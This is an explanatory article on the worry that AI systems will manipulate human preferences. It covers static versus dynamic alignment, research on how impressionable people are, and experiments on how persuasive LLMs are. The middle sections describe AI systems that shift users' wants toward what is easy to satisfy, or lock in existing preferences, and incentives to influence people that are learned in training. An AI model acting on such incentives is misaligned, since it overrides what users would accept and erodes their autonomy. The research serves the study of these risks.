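# Human impressionability and AI persuasion as reasons to worry about manipulated preferences

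## What is the worry, and what are static and dynamic AI systems?

The worry about manipulated preferences is that AI systems will change what people want, in ways those people would not accept. It arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that do what people want. Much of the field takes those wants as given and works on getting systems to serve them. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, object that current methods typically rely on static representations of human preferences, while real preferences emerge partly through interaction with the AI. A system could then satisfy users either by giving them what they want or by shifting their wants towards what it already gives them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that a definition of alignment based only on satisfaction does not distinguish between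 these outcomes.

The worry that AI systems could manipulate people's preferences usually rests on two claims. The first is that people are impressionable, meaning that outside influence can change their beliefs, attitudes and preferences. The second is that AI systems are good at persuasion, which means changing those same things through communication. Experiments can test how far each claim holds. Whether a persuasive system would use this ability is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on whether the system keeps the goals it acquired in training or follows whatever people currently want.

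### Preferences, beliefs and attitudes

Suppose a shopper buys fluoride toothpaste. She believes that fluoride prevents cavities, a claim about the world that a dentist could show her evidence for or against. She has a favourable attitude towards the brand, which a survey might record as 8 out of 10. She also has a preference for fluoride toothpaste over herbal, meaning that she would take the fluoride tube if offered both.

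The toothpaste example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), which defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". An attitude need not involve a comparison. In *Attitudes*, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021) adopt the conventional definition of an attitude as a tendency to evaluate a particular thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. They add that outside evidence can settle at least some beliefs but few attitudes. People from very different groups will agree on the temperature at which water freezes, for example, but keep disagreeing about politics and art.

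The shopper's preference can change in two ways. If she stops believing that fluoride works, she may switch to the herbal toothpaste while caring about her teeth as much as before. She may also get tired of the mint without changing any of her beliefs. Philosophers call the first kind doxastic preference change and the second valuational. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of doxastic change, a person assigns a fixed value to every complete way the world could be, and values an option at the probability-weighted average of the values of the worlds in which it comes true. New information changes the probabilities, which can change how the person ranks the options even though the value of each world stays the same.

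The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and income could explain most of what people take for changing tastes, including the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives reasons to doubt that this covers every case. The dispute matters here because a change in information and a change in taste need different remedies. If a chatbot talks the shopper out of fluoride with a false claim, a correction may bring her back, but if it changes her taste, there is no false claim to correct.

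Preferences also differ in depth. Kanwal and Tran sort them into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A system that can change which toothpaste someone buys, a fairly shallow preference, may have no influence on what that person thinks a good life is. Evidence about one layer therefore can't be applied to another without further argument.

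### Static and dynamic alignment

The terms "static" and "dynamic" alignment come from an essay on an online AI alignment forum. The essay begins with an ambiguity in the phrase "what humans want" and describes it using two terms from philosophy, *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said").

A customer asks a shopkeeper for the plant with the most flowers on the table. On the de re reading, the customer wants a particular plant, which happens to have the most flowers, and would still want it if the shopkeeper set down another with twice as many. On the de dicto reading, the customer wants whichever plant has the most flowers, and so would want the new one instead.

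An AI system can be aligned with "what humans want" either statically or dynamically. Under static alignment, it keeps pursuing what people wanted when they trained it, even if they later change their minds. Under dynamic alignment, it updates its goals as people's wants change. In the essay's example, people train a system to promote welfare, then later widen their idea of welfare to include flourishing in Aristotle's sense, roughly the full exercise of human capacities over a life. The static system keeps promoting welfare as people first understood it, while the dynamic system adopts the wider idea.

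The same essay gives a smaller example, in which parents ask a robot babysitter to stop their children arguing, then later decide that constructive arguments are good for the children. A static babysitter keeps breaking up every argument. It has to track the children's moods, but it can do its job, though less well, without tracking the parents' opinions. A dynamic babysitter also has to monitor the parents and check its working goals against theirs.

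The author also sketches how training might produce each kind. Developers would train a dynamic system by rewarding it for recognising and fulfilling any desire a person expresses. They would also change the desires during training (first A, then B and no longer A), so that the system learns to serve present wants instead of everything anyone has ever wanted. To train a static system, they would show it the same variety of desires but reward it only for fulfilling those that match one fixed description. The author concludes that static alignment is easier to produce and therefore more likely, while dynamic alignment is better in most situations. No experiment supports this reasoning, and the author concedes that the differences in speed and complexity may be slight. The two kinds would also be hard to tell apart after training, because they behave identically until people change their minds.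 A tester would have to give the system convincing evidence that people had done so.

Real products are hard to classify as simply static or dynamic. The essay lists "follow instructions" as a possible goal for a static system. A system with that fixed goal would follow today's instructions and look dynamic until people wanted something other than an instruction-follower. Dynamic alignment is also ambiguous, because people can want conflicting things at once. Suppose someone resolves on New Year's Day to exercise for half an hour every day. Late one January evening, they haven't exercised and very much want to go to bed. Both are current preferences, and "do what people want now" doesn't settle which one the system should follow.

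Alignment researchers had already used the Latin terms for a different purpose. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and specifies that he means this de dicto. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them counts as aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano is concerned with honest error at a single moment, whereas the forum essay is about change over time. Influence matters there because a system that tracks or resists changes in human preferences may also be able to cause or prevent them.

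### The argument in steps

The essay moves from these definitions to the worry very quickly. Laid out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. People are impressionable, so outside influence can change what they want.
2. AI systems are persuasive, and becoming more so.
3. So AI systems could change people's preferences, including in ways those people would not accept.
4. Each design may also give a system a reason to do this. A dynamic system meets its goal more easily if people want things that are easy to provide. A static system meets its goal more easily if people keep the preferences it already serves, and so keep helping it.
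5. So the worry applies to static and dynamic systems alike.

One sentence in the original version of the essay combined human impressionability with AI's skill at influence and concluded that people should worry "in both cases". The author dropped that sentence in a heavy revision in March 2025. The new version keeps the incentives in step 4 and adds that they become more concerning as AI models get better at persuasion. It also predicts that the potential profits from persuasive AI will probably override moral objections to it.

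The revised argument emphasizes AI systems' ability to persuade, which has plainly grown over the past ten years, while human impressionability has presumably stayed much the same. But the argument still tacitly assumes some version of step 1, the premise it dropped, because greater persuasive ability threatens people's preferences only to the extent that those preferences can be changed.

"In both cases" also combines two claims that need different support. The first is that people are equally exposed under either design. Steps 1 to 3 partly support this, because they don't mention the design. A person who would give way to a good argument from a dynamic system would give way to the same argument from a static one. The second claim is that each design has its own incentive to influence people. This needs a separate argument for each design, because the incentives differ. A dynamic system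 has an incentive to move preferences towards whatever is easy to satisfy, while a static system has an incentive towards lock-in, keeping preferences as they are when people might otherwise have changed them. One incentive could exist without the other. A system with a strong incentive but little persuasive skill would also be a smaller problem than step 4 alone suggests.

If nobody can prevent the influence, the essay considers the dynamic kind less bad, because it leaves people a range of possible preferences, however narrowed, while the static kind leaves them only the ones they started with. The essay also accepts some influence. For example, an AI may try to persuade someone to have fruit with their toast instead of chocolate spread, as long as they remain able to choose the chocolate. People disagree about where acceptable persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and step 3 depends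 on the answer.

### Where the influence comes from

A system doesn't need a reason of its own to change people's preferences, though step 4 makes it sound as though it does. A campaign or a shop can instruct a chatbot to argue for something, and the chatbot will do so with no stake in the outcome. Choosing between static and dynamic alignment offers little protection against this, because the person instructing the system may not be the person it is persuading. A system that perfectly tracks what its operator currently wants will try to change the preferences of the operator's customers if the operator wants it to.

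Training can also give a system an incentive to influence people without anyone asking for it. If training rewards an outcome such as approval or hours of use, the system can learn to change people in ways that produce more of that outcome. Theorists can work out which objectives favour such behaviour, but Christiano warns against equating a system's incentives with the objective that training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it is wrong to say that a human has an incentive to maximise reproductive fitness. A system trained on an objective that rewards influence may therefore not have learned to influence people, and finding out requires testing the trained system.

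Preferences can also shift as an unintended side effect of ordinary use. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens with recommender systems, the software that picks the next song or video. A company tunes its recommender to increase clicks, purchases or time on the site. Acting on the recommendations changes what people like, because behaviour shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. The recommender then learns from the new behaviour and recommends more of the same.

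Kanwal and Tran cite two studies of Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, altering the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed. A sample that large can detect a very small shift, so the number of users doesn't indicate the size of the effect. In the other, people randomly assigned to lose access to Facebook before the 2018 US election consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Both studies show that a platform can affect people without trying to persuade them. However, they measured emotions, attitudes and habits, so they don't directly show a change in what people want.

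The sources can be hard to separate in a working product. A company chooses the objective, the system learns how to meet it, and the layout of the app does some of the pushing. Kanwal and Tran build part of this separation into their model:

P(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and b is the person's beliefs, and the primes mark their values one step later. The system's action, a, comes from its learned behaviour. Designers and institutions determine m, the way the product presents information and frames choices. Both a and m can change θ, so researchers who observe only the change in θ cannot tell which was responsible. Similarly, if researchers tell a chatbot to argue for a policy and opinions shift, they have measured what it can do on instruction, but they would need a different experiment to learn whether it would do so unprompted.

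### How to read the measurements

A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a set of answers is. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one SD of the average. Researchers divide effects by the SD so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and their answers have an SD of 25. A message that raises the average by 5 points then has an effect of 0.2 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

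A percentage point (pp) is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If support goes from 20% to 25%, it has risen by 5 pp, or by a quarter in relative terms. Researchers who score attitudes from 0 to 100 sometimes report shifts on that scale in percentage points too. A 5 pp shift then means the average answer moved five points along the scale, which can happen without anyone changing sides.

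In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to a message or conversation and question them afterwards. A comparison group gets something neutral or nothing. Because assignment is random, researchers can conclude that the message caused any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance. The drawback is that participants are there to pay attention, and they often answer within minutes. Albarracin and colleagues note that an attitude can be a stable memory or a judgement formed on the spot from whatever is in mind. An immediate shift on a rating scale could be either, and only a later follow-up can show whether it lasted.

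A field experiment also randomises, but it does so while people go about their ordinary activities, as in the study that removed access to Facebook. People in the field can ignore a message, hear the other side from a friend, or forget what they read, so the conditions are closer to those that the worry is about. However, researchers have less control. They often cannot tell who read the message, and an effect that looked clear in a survey can become too small to distinguish from the other influences on people.

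## How easily do people's preferences change?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists, economists and political scientists studied how far outside influence can change what people want. Their results seem to conflict. In one classroom experiment, people who had just considered a high arbitrary number offered over three times as much for a keyboard as people who had considered a low one. In other experiments, a survey trick led people to argue for policies they had rejected minutes earlier. Yet in field experiments, election campaigns have changed almost nobody's vote.

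Much of this conflicting evidence fits the idea that preferences change easily when they are weak, unfamiliar or about something unimportant, and are hard to change when they are settled. However, several findings go against this idea.

### Preferences constructed on the spot

Economists usually assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, and that choices reveal those preferences. By contrast, *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) presents the view, developed over three decades of research on decisions, that people often construct a preference while answering the question, using whatever cues are available.

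The main evidence is a pattern called preference reversal. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another offers a 10% chance of winning $90. Both are worth $9 on average. Many people pick the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot when asked what each bet is worth to them. If they were consulting a stored preference, they should rank the bets the same way both times.

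If many preferences don't exist until someone asks about them, a persuader who arrives at the right moment has no existing preference to overcome. But a preference that someone makes up for one decision may not outlast it. Simon et al. (2008) conclude from their experiments that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain later decisions. In that case, a system that swayed a purchase might leave the buyer's later choices much as they would have been. Experiments on prices, however, suggest that people's first answers persist.

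### Anchored prices

Anchoring is the effect of one number on a later numerical answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether a purchase went through, so a careless answer could cost money.

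Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth would pay only $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, whatever their number. The anchor changed how much they would pay for a keyboard, but not which of the two gadgets they valued more.

To rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know what a keyboard was worth, Ariely and colleagues played people an unpleasant noise and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. People who had first considered an offer of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. The gap remained after nine rounds of listening and pricing, and also when the sounds and payments were increased tenfold. In that version, though, the anchor had no detectable effect on where people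 ranked the noise in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus.

In a further experiment, people saw three different anchors in a row, and the first influenced their final price more than the most recent. The researchers attribute this to people treating their first answer as a precedent and keeping later answers consistent with it. Their choices then look orderly, as if they came from a stable preference, although the starting point was arbitrary.

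Later researchers mostly found weaker anchoring effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they had failed to replicate the original result. But Uri, Joe and Leif argued in a 2013 Data Colada blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new data were entirely consistent with it.

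The clearest failure to find an anchoring effect comes from Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. Each of 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. The researchers used dice so that nobody could mistake the price for a hint about the wine's value. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that their sample gave them a 99% chance of detecting the effect they had planned for.

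Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price people named. The anchor therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in prices. The correlation was 0.21 for random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some apparent relevance to the product.

Ioannidis and colleagues pooled a smaller set of studies and found no effect for random anchors. The two teams seem to disagree mostly about what counts as random. Li and colleagues count social security numbers as random, but Ioannidis and colleagues class them as questionable because about a third of participants in an earlier experiment had thought their number was informative. Their interpretation is that anchors work when people mistake them for information about what a thing is worth.

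If that is right, much of anchoring is a change in belief that affects the price people give, and better information might undo it. The wine results support this. The noise results are harder to explain this way because the noise has no market price and people had already heard it, though some may still have taken the experimenter's 10 or 50 cents as a suggested price.

Factual guesses seem easier to anchor than valuations. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* notes that a large replication project found stronger anchoring on factual questions than the original study did, while results for product prices have been inconsistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering many kinds of judgment, found an average difference of 0.83 SD between judgments made after high and low anchors, with smaller or no effects when the anchors were random numbers.

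For anchoring to work, people also have to think about the number. Dogerlioglu-Demir and Koçaş (2014) reported in *Seemingly incidental anchoring* that a number merely present in the surroundings, such as one in a restaurant's name, could change what people would pay. A later team found no significant evidence of this, although ordinary anchoring worked well in the same experiments.

### Choice blindness

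Anchoring experiments ask people questions they may have no answer to, while choice blindness experiments test whether people notice when someone else changes a choice they have already made.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, in some rounds, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these rounds. Including those who mentioned a problem later raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Some explained their choice by citing a feature that only the wrong face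 had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

The same thing happens with food. Hall (2010), working with the same group, secretly switched samples that people had just tasted or smelled, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when cinnamon-apple was switched with bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half of the switches.

People might miss a switch just because they don't check, so missing it doesn't show that their preference has changed. Some later experimenters therefore asked participants to rate or choose again, and found that people leaned towards the option they wrongly believed they had picked. In one experiment with faces, this shift had disappeared a week later.

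People can miss changes to their stated opinions about morality and politics, as well as to their opinions about strangers' faces. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a survey that secretly reversed two of each participant's answers. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had originally said. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment during a Swedish election campaign that altered people's answers on issues dividing the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some changed how they intended to vote.

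In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried the method in Argentina and, unlike the earlier work, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't spotted the alteration, so some may have partly sensed that something was wrong.

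*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such changes last in two experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants marked on a scale how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals, such as putting the state back in charge of elementary schools. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. Participants read each answer aloud and could correct it at any time. Half of them also had to explain their reasons. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

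Participants accepted about half of the false answers. When they rated the proposals again that day, 73% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the false side of the scale. A week later, 41% and 47% were on that side. By comparison, only 12% and 17% of unaltered answers crossed the midpoint within the week. Having to give reasons increased the immediate shift by about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

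These percentages make the lasting effect look larger than it probably was. Participants tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of, and such answers may drift more anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. By that comparison, attitudes moved 12 or 13 points immediately. After a week, the remaining shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, which is still a lot for a few minutes in which nobody offered an argument.

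Memory might account for part of the shift. In a related experiment, *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants later tried to recall their earlier answers. When they had missed an alteration, 68% of their recalled answers had moved towards the false version. Someone who misremembers having supported a policy may give the same answer again to be consistent, without wanting the policy any more than before. But people who sincerely believe they hold a view, and defend it when asked, are hard to distinguish from people who do hold it.

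Few persuaders can secretly edit a record of what someone thinks, so choice blindness is better evidence about how people know their own minds than about how well ordinary persuasion works.

### Nudges

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them, for example by enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 SD, which would suggest that people's choices are quite easy to steer.

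Averages like this can be too high because researchers and journals favour positive results. Small studies that happen to find a large effect are more likely to be published than similar studies that find nothing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with statistical methods that try to correct for the missing studies. They estimated an average effect of 0.04 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. They also found that results varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does very little.

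Correcting for unseen studies involves guesswork. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this by obtaining the full records of two large American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. They compared these records, which covered 126 trials and 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 percentage points in the nudge units' trials. The researchers attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

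An effect of 1.4 percentage points is real, and useful to a government that can get it for the price of rewording a letter. But it is an effect on behaviour, and someone who gets a flu jab because of a reminder may have wanted it all along. If behaviour also shapes preferences, as Franklin and colleagues argue, a nudge may eventually change what people want. Take-up rates can't show whether that happened.

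### Advertisements and campaigns

Political campaigns openly try to change what people would choose, and spend heavily on it. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context…* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved viewers' rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was below one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero.

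A small average effect can hide large effects that cancel out, for example if an advertisement wins over independents and annoys partisans. The researchers looked for this and found similarly small effects for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in both the primaries and the general election.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 existing field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising, and added nine new ones. Its best estimate is that these methods have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Contacting voters months before election day sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't use party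 labels to decide.

This fits what researchers see when they follow people over time. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which party affiliation stayed the same across almost four decades, and only a minority of individual attitudes fluctuated. Their own participants also gave nearly the same answers a week later on the proposals the software had left alone.

Small effects can still be harmful, since a campaign that shifts half a percent of voters could decide a close election. Most of these experiments could not rule out an effect of that size for any single advertisement. But their results are evidence against the idea that a determined persuader can usually change what people want.

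### Social media feeds

Unlike advertisements, social media feeds are something people return to every day, and people rarely think of a feed's ordering as an attempt to persuade them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the Facebook experiment on emotions mentioned earlier, in which the company hid some emotional posts from people's feeds for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effects were around 0.02 standard deviations. The study became notorious because Facebook had not asked users for specific consent, and many people who heard about it probably imagined a much bigger effect.

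Longer experiments with ranking have had mixed results. Before the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. They spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

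Two more recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. After ten days during the 2024 campaign, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. That is a small change for one person, but the researchers compare it to roughly three years of change in the American public.

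Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report a seven-week experiment from 2023 in which they assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party identification did not change. Users who switched the algorithm off did not move in the opposite direction. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off.

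This may also explain why Guess and colleagues found so little change. They only took an algorithm away from people who had already used it for years, and by then it may already have had most of its effect on them. If so, experiments that remove an influence will tend to understate its effect.

### Are people gullible?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier draws on failures of mass persuasion to argue that people are not gullible. He reasons that communication would not have lasted if it routinely harmed listeners, so people should have evolved ways to filter what they hear. They check whether a message fits what they already believe, whether the argument is good, and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. When they find no reason to accept a message, they mostly ignore it. On his account, propaganda succeeds mostly when it matches what people were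 already inclined to think, and many false beliefs spread because holding them has no bad consequences for the believer.

The campaign experiments fit this account well. Choice blindness fits it less well, but doesn't refute it, because Mercier's filters apply to what other people say, and participants in those experiments thought they were looking at their own opinions. Anchoring with a social security number is harder to explain, since a sensible filter should discard the number. The Amsterdam experiment suggests that people discard a number when they can see for themselves that it is random. Ioannidis and colleagues still attribute the anchoring found in other experiments to gullibility, because people can be led to treat a useless number as relevant. This view is closer to Mercier's than it sounds, since people can have defences and still misjudge what they are shown.

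### Do weak preferences move and settled ones resist?

Several results support the reconciliation. In the anchoring experiments, anchors easily shifted the prices people gave when they had no firm price in mind, but people still ranked similar products consistently. Ioannidis and colleagues found larger effects for unfamiliar goods than for familiar ones among studies where people could have taken the anchor for information. Swedish participants noticed more of the false answers when they had been confident in their original ones. Campaigns persuade more when voters have no party label to rely on. X's algorithm changed users' views on current events but not their party identification.

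Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain how easily preferences change. If it did, the lotteries that Fudenberg and colleagues used should have been easy to anchor, and independents and primary voters should have responded more to the 2016 advertisements, but neither happened. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, people who described themselves as politically involved caught no more of the false answers than anyone else. Confidence helped participants notice an alteration, but it did not predict how far their attitudes moved afterwards. The changes also differ in how long they last. The shift in preferences for faces had vanished after a week in one experiment, while part of the shift in political attitudes remained. Even partisans can move a little. *Depolarizing American voters* describes how false feedback made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to rival candidates,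 at least for the moment.

There is little evidence on whether higher stakes make preferences harder to change. Ariely and colleagues still found anchoring when they raised the stakes tenfold, and Li and colleagues found no clear difference between studies with and without real money, although *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with smaller effects. All of these stakes were low compared with those of a career or a marriage. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) had people who were struggling with a major choice, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, toss a virtual coin, and followed them for months. Those assigned a change by the toss were more likely to make it. But these people were undecided, so the result is weak evidence about settled preferences. The main evidence that people's deepest preferences resist change is still that they look stable when nobody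 is trying very hard to change them.

The strength of a preference therefore explains only part of the pattern. Whether people recognise an attempt to influence them also seems to matter. The larger effects came from a number that looked like a price and an answer that looked like the participant's own, while the smallest came from advertisements that everyone knew were advertisements. But the experiments were very different from one another, and none varied both factors together, so the pattern could have other causes.

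There is also at least one clear exception. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla showed that door-to-door canvassers who openly hoped to change minds could reduce prejudice against transgender people in a conversation of about ten minutes, and the change was still measurable three months later. Political scientists were excited by the result because so little else had worked. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and listened to the answers. A conversational AI system can at least attempt this, unlike an advertisement.

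## How persuasive are AI systems in conversation, and why?

When researchers told AI systems to copy the canvassers' technique of asking about people's own experiences and listening to the answers, the systems persuaded people less than when they were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Telling the systems to provide facts and evidence worked much better. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports these results from three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues and 19 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

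On average, a conversation of about nine minutes with an AI system moved people's attitudes by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Political advertisements usually shift attitudes far less, and newer models have since been more persuasive than debating champions. Models seem to be persuasive mainly because they can fit many factual claims into a conversation, though this explains changes in attitudes better than what people do afterwards.

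### How the experiments work

Most of these studies are survey experiments that follow the same steps. A participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, has a text conversation with a model that the researchers have told to argue for the statement, and then rates it again. Other participants, whom the researchers assign at random to a control group, chat about something neutral or don't chat at all. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings:

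effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group

Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

An average effect of 9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Paid participants may be unusually attentive. In the 2025 experiments, however, they stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could leave after two and still collect their fee.

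### How large the effects are

A model persuades people more in a conversation than with a single message. In the published version of the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, a message moved attitudes by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

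The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training method and instructions they had tested with personal information about each participant. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. Some of that difference is to be expected, because people who disagree have more room to move.

Elections are a harder test of persuasion because campaigns struggle to change votes. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, describes a study by Lin and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which tested AI conversations with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted candidate preferences and voting intentions, often by a few points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained more than a month later.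 Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts these effects at several times those of typical political advertisements. A typical advertisement has almost no effect, so the effects of the AI conversations can still be modest.

### AI systems against human persuaders

In early comparisons, AI systems were not clearly more persuasive than people. A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which Tadepalli summarises, covered seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that AI and human persuaders were about equally effective on average. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a smaller comparison with 200 participants, also found them roughly equal.

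The results of the seven studies varied widely, however. Most of the variation came from which model the researchers used, what topic it argued about, and whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message. An average across older models and one-off messages is a poor guide to how persuasive a recent model is in a live conversation. But several studies in which AI did well compared it only with online workers, who had little training in persuasion.

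In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give humans a better chance. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. They also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and held a tournament to find the most persuasive tenth of 1,154 online workers. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000. Across four experiments, the humans and several leading AI models held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human.

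The table shows how far each group moved attitudes, compared with a neutral conversation, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
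| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The coached debaters' lead comes from a separate analysis, so the two figures in that row add up to a slightly larger AI effect than in the others.)

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. When the researchers estimated each persuader's ability separately, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI, and the best was about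 four points behind.

The average effect includes many people who changed sides. Among participants who had opposed a statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

The conditions favored the AI in some ways. Everyone communicated by text. Speech might help human persuaders, although the researchers cite recent studies in which video added little to the persuasiveness of political messages. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. They were talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor.

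The final experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more, an effect more than three times as large. But it is easy to give away part of a bonus you have just received, and the result might not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

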